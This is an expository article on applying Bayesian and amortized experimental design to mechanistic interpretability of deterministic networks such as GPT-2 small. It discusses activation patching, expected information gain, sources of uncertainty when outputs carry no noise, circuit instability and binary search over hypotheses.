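# Simulator-based and amortized experimental design for deterministic neural networks

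## What does it mean to design an experiment on a trained network?

Experimental design is the part of statistics that deals with choosing what to measure. For example, an agronomist decides which plots to fertilise, and a psychologist decides which question to ask a volunteer next. Bayesian experimental design assigns a probability to each candidate explanation, then ranks the possible experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about those explanations.

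The same problem of choice arises when the subject is a trained artificial neural network. Training produces a program made of millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and usually nobody knows how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal parts. They disable or overwrite a part and observe what happens to the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, describes the usual exploratory routine as a sweep in which researchers patch the components one at a time to see which of them matter. That works well enough when components act separately. When components can compensate for one another, the informative experiments involve combinations, and there are far too many combinations to run.

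### The network as a fixed function

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and hands on the result. One complete trip from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers in between are activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on the statistics of interpretability experiments, writes a small network as

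H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. An intervention replaces one of these equations. It might set one coordinate of H₂ to zero, whatever f₂ would have produced there, and everything downstream then follows from the altered value. No step involves chance. Given the input and the intervention, as Asiaee points out, there is only one possible output. (Chatbots do give different replies to the same question, but that is because the software around the network picks words at random in proportion to the network's scores. The scores themselves come from a forward pass like the one above.)

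GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, is a much-studied example. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head carries information from one position in a text to another. It adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this additive structure as one reason why transformers, the family GPT-2 belongs to, are suited to being analyzed part by part. At the end of the pass, every word in the vocabulary has a score, called its logit.

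In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. Three heads in the later layers, which they called Name Mover Heads, seemed to do the last step by copying the right name to the output.

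An obvious test is to ablate those heads, which means removing their contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The crudest version sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. So they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about *which* name the head was carrying but preserves the fact that it was carrying a name. When they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally move the name had started to do so.

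Activation patching takes the replacement value from a different input. It needs two sentences that differ in one respect, for instance the original and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, making John the right answer. The experimenter runs the network on one sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting a chosen component with its stored value, and reads the output. Copying from the original into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

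Asiaee ran the denoising test on GPT-2 small, restoring the three Name Mover Heads and scoring the result as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_original − g_corrupted)

where g is the logit difference, and with the score clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The mean recovery was 0.964. So putting three heads back restores nearly all of the behaviour, and taking them out costs nearly none of it. The two figures come from different set-ups and nobody should do arithmetic with them, but there's no contradiction: this is how a system with spare parts behaves. Someone who had run only one of the two experiments would have come away with a rather different idea of how important the heads are.

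### Hypothesis, design, outcome

A hypothesis, θ, is a possible explanation of how the network computes something, precise enough to predict the result of an intervention. An example is "Only the three Name Mover Heads write the name to the output." "Attention is important for names" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

The experimenter chooses the design, ξ, which consists of the inputs, the intervention and the quantity to read out. In the knockout above, the inputs were a set of sentences from the Mary-and-John templates, the intervention replaced all Name Mover outputs with their averages, and the readout was the logit difference. The outcome, y, is the measured value of the readout, here a logit difference of about 3.4, which is 5% lower than before the intervention.

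The choice of ξ can reverse an experiment's conclusion, as Wang and colleagues found in the same network. They had proposed a circuit of 26 heads, meaning a subset of the network's components that does the task. If the circuit is complete, knocking out any subset of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full network about equally. But 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, around 67 million, which is too many to test. When they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit looked complete. Then they built subsets one head at a time, each time adding whichever head widened the gap between circuit and network, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the original effect. The network and the circuit were the same in every test, and the search that found these gaps used no information theory.

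### What an experiment is worth

Bayesian updating uses the outcome of an experiment to revise beliefs about the hypotheses. Each hypothesis θ has a prior probability p(θ) and implies a probability for every possible outcome y of a design ξ, called the likelihood p(y|θ,ξ). After observing the outcome, the experimenter multiplies each prior by the likelihood of that outcome and rescales the products to sum to one. This gives the posterior probabilities p(θ|y,ξ).

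Suppose a researcher gives probability 0.8 to "the Name Movers work alone" and 0.2 to "other heads can stand in for them" before the knockout. A fall of less than 10% has probability 0.05 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. (All four probabilities are made up.) The observed fall is 5%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each hypothesis gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing each product by their sum raises the probability of the stand-in hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.75.

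To compare designs in advance one needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard choice is Shannon entropy:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally probable hypotheses has three. A yes-or-no experiment can remove at most one bit on average, so the number of bits sets a minimum number of experiments. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) group candidate models into classes, with two models in the same class if no permitted intervention can tell them apart. They prove that with yes-or-no outcomes and C classes, any procedure guaranteed to give the right answer needs at least log₂ C interventions, rounded up, in the worst case. An outcome with many possible values, such as a logit difference, can provide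 more than one bit.

The expected information gain of a design is the entropy now minus the entropy that will remain on average:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ|y,ξ)]

H(θ) measures how unsure the experimenter is about the hypothesis before the experiment. E[H(θ|y,ξ)] measures how unsure they will be after seeing the outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes. In the example, H(θ) is 0.72 bits. A small fall leaves 0.81 bits, which is more than before, because it turns a fairly confident belief into a doubtful one. A large fall leaves 0.45 bits. The small fall has probability 0.16, so the average remaining entropy is 0.51 bits and the EIG is 0.21 bits. The EIG is never negative, even though a single outcome can increase uncertainty.

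There is another way to write the same quantity, in terms of outcomes:

EIG(ξ) = H(y|ξ) − E[H(y|θ,ξ)]

Here H(y|ξ) measures how hard the outcome is to predict with all the hypotheses still in play. E[H(y|θ,ξ)] measures how hard it would remain to predict if somebody revealed the true hypothesis. For the knockout these come to 0.63 and 0.42 bits, and the difference is again 0.21. It has to be. Bayes' rule implies that

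p(θ|y,ξ) / p(θ) = p(y|θ,ξ) / p(y|ξ)

and averaging the logarithm of the left side gives the formula in terms of hypotheses, while averaging the logarithm of the right side gives the formula in terms of outcomes. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) contains the derivation line by line. The shared value is also known as the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome.

The outcome version is often more convenient. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that the hypothesis version requires a new posterior for every candidate design and possible outcome, so 1,000 designs with 10 outcomes each would require 10,000 updates before the first experiment. The outcome version uses only current beliefs, and outcomes are usually simpler than hypotheses. It also shows that a good experiment is one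 whose outcome is hard to predict overall, even though each hypothesis alone predicts it with high certainty, because the hypotheses disagree. If every hypothesis makes the outcome a coin toss, the outcome is unpredictable but the hypotheses agree, so both terms equal one bit and the EIG is zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which two patching experiments score differently. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Suppose C is equally likely to be an AND gate, which needs both inputs to be right, or an OR gate, which needs only one. Patching a corrupted value of A into a normal run breaks the output if the gate is AND and does nothing if it is OR, so the experiment yields one bit of information. Restoring C in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back under both hypotheses, so it yields zero bits.

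### Formulas, simulators and policies

So far, we have assumed that a formula gives p(y|θ,ξ), the probability density of any outcome. That is realistic if, say, a hypothesis predicts a logit difference of 3.4 and the measurements scatter around it in a bell curve of known width. Many scientific models, however, are programs with random steps. Running one produces a possible outcome, but calculating that outcome's probability would mean summing over every internal path that could have led to it. Such a program is called a simulator, and a method that needs only its samples is called likelihood-free. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note that defining an EIG requires only a process that generates hypotheses and outcomes together. Estimating it from samples is harder, and one approach is to train an auxiliary network, called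 a neural critic, to do it.

Circuits fit this description. Wang and colleagues made their circuit runnable by ablating everything outside it. To sample what the hypothesis predicts, one can draw a random sentence from the templates, run the circuit on it with the chosen intervention, and record the logit difference. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution without requiring a formula for it. Wang and colleagues used the circuit to evaluate their explanation, not to choose experiments, so treating it as a simulator is an extension of their work that they did not test.

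Experiments also tend to come in sequences. Rainforth and colleagues describe the traditional procedure as a loop: search for the design with the highest EIG under current beliefs, run it, update, and search again. The search and the update can both be slow, and both must happen between experiments. The alternative is a design policy, an auxiliary network trained beforehand on simulated experiments, which takes the record of designs and outcomes so far and returns the next design in a single forward pass. This amortizes the computation, since most of it is done once, in training, and each later decision takes very little. Amortization is clearly useful for a survey that thousands of people will take, the sort of case Rainforth and colleagues have in mind, but less obviously so for a single network that stays unchanged and available for as many experiments as anyone wants to run.

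A more basic difficulty is that these methods were developed in fields like psychology, clinical trials and particle physics, where repeating an experiment can give a different result. The likelihood describes that spread, and E[H(y|θ,ξ)] measures it. With the same sentence and intervention, GPT-2 small returns the same logit difference on every run, so there is no spread. In the circuit-as-simulator example, all the randomness came from drawing the sentence.

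Rainforth and colleagues address this briefly. They write that the outcome should count as a random variable before the experiment, even if the underlying process is not stochastic, because the experimenter is still uncertain about it. This makes the definitions apply, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. The 0.05 and the 0.6 in the knockout example were invented, and it isn't clear what the true values would describe for a network that gives the same answer every time the experiment is run.

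## If the outputs carry no noise, what is left to be uncertain about?

An experimenter studying a deterministic network may still not know which hypothesis is right, what the network will output on a run nobody has done yet, whether the sampled inputs are typical, or how far even the best hypothesis is from what the network does.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty about which hypothesis is right may remain however many experiments one runs, because two hypotheses may predict the same result for every permitted intervention. The experimenter can then at most identify the right class of hypotheses, in the sense of Khanzadeh and colleagues.

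An output is also unknown until someone computes it. The thousandth decimal digit of π is fixed, but a person who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten. Statisticians who work on computer experiments, which study slow programs such as climate models, call this "code uncertainty". Running the program once on an input removes the uncertainty completely for that input.

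Code uncertainty wouldn't matter if runs took no time and few were needed. *Bayesian Learning* (2021), an overview of Bayesian methods, gives the example of a program that takes two seconds per run, so 10,000 runs may take up to six hours. A forward pass of GPT-2 small is faster, but there are far more experiments to choose from. At an assumed rate of a hundred passes a second, knocking out each of the 67 million subsets of the 26-head circuit would take almost eight days for a single sentence.

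The usual remedy is an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the program's output at inputs nobody has tried. *Bayesian Learning* describes a tutorial by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who uses a Gaussian process for this. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and it returns a prediction with bounds around it. The bounds widen away from the inputs already run, and for a program with one input they are widest halfway between two runs. So one can have a probability distribution over the output of a program that contains no randomness, because the distribution comes from an assumption about smoothness. Applying this to attention heads is an analogy, and the assumption may fail there. Knocking out two Name Movers seems similar to knocking out all three, but if backup heads start up only when all three are knocked out, the first result is a poor guide to the second.

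Researchers usually want to know about a whole class of sentences, so their results depend on which sentences they sample. Two researchers who draw different sets of 100 Mary-and-John sentences will get slightly different averages. O'Hagan, Kennedy and Oakley (1999) study a similar problem, which they call uncertainty analysis, of finding the distribution of a program's output given a distribution over its inputs. All the randomness in the output comes from the inputs. In their case the input distribution often expresses an expert's doubt about the true input values, whereas for a language model it describes the sentences of interest.

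Finally, there is discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, fit the adjustable parameters of a computer model to physical measurements, and they try to correct for the gap that remains even at the best-fitting values. With neural networks the roles swap. The network now supplies the data, and the hypothesis is the imperfect model. The 26-head circuit is an example, since some knockouts affect it and the full network very differently. More data will expose a discrepancy but won't shrink it. For that one needs a better hypothesis. (The vocabulary isn't uniform. *Validation of a computer code for the energy consumption of a building* (2018) uses "code uncertainty" for discrepancy, so it's worth checking which meaning a given paper has in mind.)

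### Two sources of real randomness

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the last digit of a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads, and if the order of addition changes between runs, the logits can change very slightly. An experimenter can measure this variation by repeating one forward pass twenty times and recording the spread, and can usually suppress it by forcing a fixed order, which slows the computation. The variation matters mostly when two logits are nearly tied or when the analysis depends on two outputs being exactly equal.

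Randomness also enters when the experimenter reads a generated word instead of a logit. Software usually picks each word with probability proportional to e raised to its logit. At the average logit difference of 3.56, the right name is e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the wrong one. This is ordinary noise, except that the experimenter knows its exact distribution, because the logits determine it. Reading the logits directly avoids the noise.

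### Three things a probability can mean

If neither of these exceptions applies, the 0.6 in the knockout example could be a degree of belief: how confident the experimenter would be of a small fall after learning that other heads can stand in for the Name Movers. The size of the fall is a fixed fact that the experimenter doesn't know yet, like the digit of π. This reading permits all of Bayesian design, including priors over hypotheses, posteriors and expected information gains. But two people with different beliefs will calculate different information gains for the same design, and neither will have made a mistake. A single degree of belief is also hard to check, though one can check whether, among many predictions to which someone gave 0.6, about 60% came true.

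Alternatively, 0.6 could be a fraction of inputs, meaning a small fall occurs on 60% of the sentences that the templates generate. The experimenter can then compute standard errors and confidence intervals, which anyone can check by drawing more sentences. But these apply only to the distribution the sentences came from, and the simple formulas for them no longer hold when the experimenter picks the inputs deliberately. This reading also doesn't give a hypothesis a probability, because GPT-2 small either has stand-in heads or it doesn't, and there is no population of GPT-2 smalls in which 75% have them.

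One can also do without probabilities. Each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, the outcome eliminates those that were wrong, and the remaining hypotheses form the version space. If four of eight hypotheses predict a large fall and four predict a small one, the knockout leaves four either way. This is enough for worst-case guarantees, such as the minimum of log₂ C interventions that Khanzadeh and colleagues proved, but not for judging one remaining hypothesis more plausible than another. A strict rule also eliminates a hypothesis that predicts a logit difference of 3.40 when the network returns 3.38, and if every hypothesis is a simplification, it will eventually eliminate them all. One can allow a tolerance or turn the discrepancy into a likelihood, but both require a judgement about how much discrepancy to accept or expect.

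An experimenter can use more than one of these readings in the same analysis. Suppose a hypothesis predicts the average effect of a knockout over all sentences from the templates. Random sampling determines how far the average effect over 100 sampled sentences is likely to be from that prediction, and Bayes' rule turns the result into a degree of belief in the hypothesis. But it is a mistake to treat the spread in the effect across sentences as doubt about the mechanism.

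### How much exact effects vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the spread over sentences. They scored edges, meaning the connections through which one component reads another's output. For a sentence x and a corrupted partner x′, the score of edge e is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e carrying its value from x′) − Y(x)

where Y is a readout such as the logit difference. For a given pair of sentences this is an exact number, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get it again. The population effect of the edge is the mean of these numbers over a stated distribution of pairs:

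μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Méloux and colleagues used three models: GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the network has to continue a prompt with a later year than the one it mentions. Exact scores take about two forward passes per edge per sentence. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 sentences would need about 6.5 million passes. They therefore computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks.

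The standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean, which is a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. They conclude that an edge's effect is a random variable and not a fixed property. That's right if one is drawing sentences at random, but it makes the network sound more erratic than it is. Suppose an edge has an effect of exactly 1.5 on half the sentences and exactly 0.5 on the other half. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its coefficient of variation is 0.5 as well, and yet someone who knows which half a sentence belongs to can predict the effect perfectly. (They also can't find a single sentence on which the edge has its average effect.)

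Real networks show structure of roughly this kind. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters, adds two numbers. Sun split the problems into 64 subtasks according to how many digits each number had, from one to eight. Within each subtask, Sun averaged the effect of removing each edge, and then compared the subtasks by how similarly they ranked the edges. The subtasks fell into about five families, including one where the two numbers had equal length and another where the first number was longer. The number of families depends on the similarity threshold, and with a lower threshold all 64 subtasks merged into one. But accuracy differed too, in some cases by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. Averaging over all addition problems would blend these families, so an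 experimenter could explain some of what looks like sampling variation by counting digits.

None of this prevents anyone from estimating a population effect. If the sentences are independent random draws, the relative standard error of the average is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of sentences:

0.5 / √100 = 0.05

So with 100 sentences the standard error is 5% of the effect, and with 400 it's 2.5%. This is very good by the standards of most experimental sciences.

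### Why more inputs don't fix a gradient approximation

Exact scores take so much computation that researchers often approximate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the readout changes with an activation, by the change the patch would make to that activation. This predicts the patch's effect by extending a straight line from the original run. When Méloux and colleagues scored edges this way, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

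They attribute this to noise that the approximation adds to the natural variation, but their own plots suggest a different explanation, at least in part. EAP's scores generally had both a lower standard deviation and a lower mean than the exact scores. The coefficient of variation rose because the mean fell proportionally more than the standard deviation. EAP is also deterministic, so the same pair of sentences always gets the same score. Its error depends on the input and needn't average out.

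A toy case shows why. Let the readout be the square of an activation a, and let the patch change a to a′. The exact effect is a′² − a². The gradient at a is 2a, so EAP predicts 2a(a′ − a), which is too low by (a′ − a)². With a = 2 and a′ = 1, the exact effect is −3 and EAP gives −4. A square is never negative, so the errors on different inputs all push in the same direction and can't cancel. As the number of inputs grows, the average score approaches

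μ(e) + b(e)

where b(e) is the average error for that edge. The scatter around this value shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. The b(e) doesn't shrink at all. Ten thousand sentences would give a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

Better approximations can reduce b(e). One of the four estimators in the study averages the gradients of the original and corrupted runs, which in the toy case gives the exact answer, (a + a′)(a′ − a). It won't be exact in a network, where the readout isn't a simple square. One can measure b(e) by computing exact scores for a modest sample of edges and comparing them with the estimates.

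### From averages to circuits

An error of 5% in the averages can change which edges end up in a circuit, because researchers usually rank the edges and keep the ones above some threshold. Suppose two edges have population effects of 1.00 and 0.97, and there's room for only one of them. With 100 sentences, a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and (for simplicity) independent errors, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.07, so the weaker edge will rank higher about one time in three. A circuit that involves many close calls like this will change when the data change, even though every average is accurate.

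To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original with replacement, so that some inputs repeated and others dropped out, and reran the whole search on each. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the two runs. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and recorded each circuit's error, the fraction of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's.

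The headline averages aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrase results cover five combinations of model and task while the others cover eight. The last two columns of the table below show averages of the detailed results over the five combinations that all three sets of results share.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard, headline | Mean error, headline | Mean Jaccard, common five | Mean error, common five |
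|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap figure looks worse on the common five, partly because the headline average includes GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the overlap was 1.00. The circuit for that task appears to have had only one edge, so full overlap was easy to reach.

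It's odd that resampling an old dataset disturbs circuits more than generating a new one. A bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh data of the same size, so the figures should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. That may be so, but the errors also differ a lot. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task, the mean error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Sampling noise alone seems unlikely to produce that gap, and some other difference between the two set-ups may be responsible.

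Some of the variation comes from the settings a researcher chooses. In the instruction-following Llama model on Greater-Than, combining scores with a median instead of a sum and changing the type of patch produced a circuit whose overlap with the study's median circuit was only 0.086. Researchers don't draw these settings at random, so there's no distribution to average over and no standard error to report. The best they can do is try several settings and report the results.

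Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if other circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. They measured instability, which means that the circuits one finds change when the data or settings change. Non-identifiability would produce instability, but so would small samples and poor approximations, which are fixable in principle.

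They also propose that a method should output a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrapped set as a first approximation. If an edge appears in 60% of the bootstrapped circuits, this particular procedure selected it in 60% of the resamples. Treating that as 60% confidence that the network uses the edge requires assuming that the procedure is sound, and an error of 0.66 gives little reason to assume that.

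### Many circuits, one mechanism?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two circuits from the same network can both work even if they share only half their edges. Their main task was copying. Given a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the network should output D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they generated three independent datasets and extracted a circuit from each with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Across five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

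The circuits differed even within a band. In the largest model, the mean overlap was 0.39 between circuits from the same band and 0.37 between circuits from different bands. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges that appeared in only one condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. The lowest figure among the five models was 81%. A circuit from one dataset also did almost exactly as well on another dataset from the same band.

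A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Small networks were therefore trained to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, and ablation in six of them confirmed that the rules used different components. The same procedure did find a difference in these networks. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule were no use for the other.

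This softens the results of Méloux and colleagues in one respect. Low overlap is weak evidence that the network computes differently on different data, because a search can pick different edges that do the same job. But this doesn't make claims about individual edges more reliable. In the copying study, only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges that every condition shared.

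This reassurance also has limits. All but the smallest Pythia model yielded circuits that kept at least 80% of the network's accuracy, whereas the bootstrapped Llama circuits disagreed with the network on 66% to 80% of inputs in two of the three tasks. Equal performance among different circuits is reassuring only if they all perform well. The choice of method may account for part of the contrast, because when Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit size, it recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy in all but the smallest model. Their circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common words, a difference they attribute to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer, but it used the same model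 family and again varied only word frequency.

Experimental design needs hypotheses that exclude each other, because the entropy formula assumes that exactly one is true. "Circuit A is enough to do the task" and "circuit B is enough to do the task" can both be true. If they are, an experimenter who assigns each a probability of 0.5 has one bit of uncertainty that no experiment can remove, because there is no single correct circuit to identify. A better question is whether the network contains two independent routes or the search found two descriptions of the same one. Makou and colleagues say that their evidence fits either answer, and that knocking out several circuits together would help to decide between them.

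## What happens to expected information gain when answers are exact?

The expected information gain is H(y|ξ) − E[H(y|θ,ξ)], where the second term accounts for noise in the outcome. If the network is deterministic and each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, this term is zero for discrete outcomes and minus infinity for continuous ones. The expected information gain therefore reduces to H(y|ξ) when outcomes are discrete, but the formula must be modified when they are continuous.

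### Discrete outcomes

Suppose the readout is whether GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one after a knockout. If every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, then H(y|θ,ξ) = 0 and

EIG(ξ) = H(y|ξ)

so an experiment is worth exactly as much as its outcome is hard to predict. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the general identity: if one variable completely determines another, their mutual information is the entropy of the determined one.

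This requires both a deterministic network and hypotheses that each predict a definite result. Vague hypotheses reduce the expected information gain (EIG), just as a noisy network would. In the knockout example with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each hypothesis allowed both a small fall and a large one, and the EIG was 0.21 bits. If "the Name Movers work alone" ruled out a small fall and "other heads can stand in for them" guaranteed one, the same knockout would have an EIG of the full 0.72 bits.

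Maximum entropy sampling chooses the experiment whose outcome is least predictable. Terejanu, Upadhyay and Miki (2011), in *Bayesian experimental design for the active nitridation of graphite by atomic nitrogen*, trace it to Shewry and Wynn in 1987, and credit Sebastiani and Wynn with extending it to parameter estimation ten years later. The extension assumes that the entropy of the noise is the same for every design. The second term of the EIG is then constant, so only the first affects the ranking of designs.

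Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, summarizes the rule as "sampling where we know the least" and tests it on a simulated planet. The planet makes its star move back and forth, and Loredo wants to estimate the period, eccentricity and size of that motion. Ten velocity measurements, each with a standard error of 8 metres per second, leave many possible orbits. Loredo draws 100 of them from the posterior, calculates the velocity each predicts at every future time, and measures next when the predictions are most spread out, on day 1,925. That measurement reduces the uncertainty about the period by more than half, and the product of the three parameters' standard deviations by a factor of about 5.8. The next two measurements reduce the product by further factors of 3.9 and 1.8.

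For a network with a fixed sentence and a discrete readout, the assumption holds because the second term is zero for every design. It can fail if the readout is an average over randomly drawn sentences. Some knockouts have much more variable effects than others, so their averages are harder to predict even for someone who knows the mechanism. Maximizing entropy alone would favor those knockouts because of their sampling noise, so the experimenter would need to subtract the second term again.

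### Three heads, eight hypotheses

A hypothetical network has three attention heads, A, B and C. Some of them may be necessary for a behaviour, and the behaviour survives a knockout only if it removes no necessary head. If the eight possible sets of necessary heads, from none to all three, are equally likely, the experimenter starts with three bits of uncertainty.

Removing A alone leaves the behaviour intact under the four hypotheses that don't include A and breaks it under the other four. The outcome is a fair coin toss and the experiment is worth 1 bit. If the experimenter removes A and B together, the behaviour survives only if the necessary set is empty or contains C alone. That is two hypotheses out of eight, so

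EIG = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.81 bits

Removing all three heads at once has an expected information gain of only 0.54 bits, because the outcome is a failure seven times out of eight, and a failure shows only that at least one head was necessary. Testing each head with a separate removal identifies the set of necessary heads exactly in three tests. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved a minimum of log₂ C tests, so no other plan is guaranteed to identify the set in fewer.

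This argument for removing heads one at a time depends on the prior. Suppose a researcher has 26 heads and thinks that each independently has a 5% chance of being necessary for the behaviour. Removing a single head almost always leaves the behaviour intact, so it gives an expected 0.29 bits of information. Removing 13 heads at once has a 51% chance of leaving it intact, so it gives almost a full bit. Laboratories pool blood samples for the same reason when they screen for a rare disease.

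It also depends on which hypotheses are listed. Suppose the heads back each other up, so the behaviour survives as long as at least one head from some set remains. There are seven possible non-empty sets. The table compares the two families of hypotheses.

| Heads removed | Survival predicted, "necessary" family | EIG (bits) | Survival predicted, "backup" family | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
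| One | 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 6 of 7 | 0.59 |
| Two | 2 of 8 | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 0.99 |
| Three | 1 of 8 | 0.54 | 0 of 7 | 0.00 |

When heads back each other up, the best first experiment removes a pair. An experimenter who considers only the "necessary" family of hypotheses will remove A, B and C one at a time, see the behaviour survive each time, and conclude that no head is necessary, which is true in a sense. But the one remaining hypothesis also predicts that the behaviour will survive the loss of all three, so removing all three has an EIG of zero and the experimenter stops. If any one of the three heads is enough to sustain the behaviour, removing all three was the experiment worth running. Loredo worries that designing experiments on the assumption that a model is correct may steer investigators away from the places where they should look for departures from it, as happens here.

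### How good is halving?

When hypotheses are equally likely and outcomes are yes-or-no, the experiment that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly has the least predictable outcome. Maximizing EIG one step at a time is then the same as generalized binary search, a procedure from computer science. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) describes it as a loop that runs the experiment with the most even split, discards the hypotheses that predicted the wrong outcome, and repeats until one hypothesis is left.

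This method is greedy because it looks only one step ahead. Finding the best complete plan is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If the available experiments divide the hypotheses unevenly, the greedy method can need many more experiments than the minimum of log₂ N for N hypotheses. For instance, if each experiment can confirm or eliminate only one hypothesis, the search must test them nearly one by one.

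Nowak proves that halving comes within a constant factor of the minimum if two conditions hold. Here, +1 stands for a predicted yes and −1 for a predicted no.

The experimenter must be able to mix experiments so that every hypothesis predicts yes about as often as no. A mix assigns a probability to each experiment. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the mix's imbalance is the largest absolute value of any hypothesis's average prediction. The coherence parameter c* is the smallest imbalance that any mix can achieve. It should be close to 0 and must be less than 1.

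Any two experiments must also be linked by a chain in which consecutive experiments are k-neighbours, meaning that at most k hypotheses predict different outcomes for them. For the theorem, experiments count as one if each hypothesis predicts the same outcome for all of them. A chain from an experiment where most hypotheses predict yes to one where most predict no must then include an experiment where they are about evenly divided, unless only a few hypotheses are left.

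The number of experiments is then at most

log N / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}

A search through the layers of GPT-2 small meets both conditions, at least in an idealized form. Suppose the right name reaches the last position of the sentence all at once, in one of the 12 layers, and the experimenter wants to find that layer. Each experiment copies the residual stream at the last position, after some layer, from the original run into the corrupted run. If the name has already arrived, this restores the right answer. Copying before the first layer never restores it, because both sentences end in the same word, and copying after the last layer always does, because the logits at that position depend only on the copied stream. If these two experiments each have probability one half, every hypothesis's predictions average zero, so c* = 0. Moving the copy by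 one layer changes the prediction of one hypothesis, so k = 1. Then λ = 2/3 and the bound is seven experiments, which is loose because ordinary bisection needs at most four.

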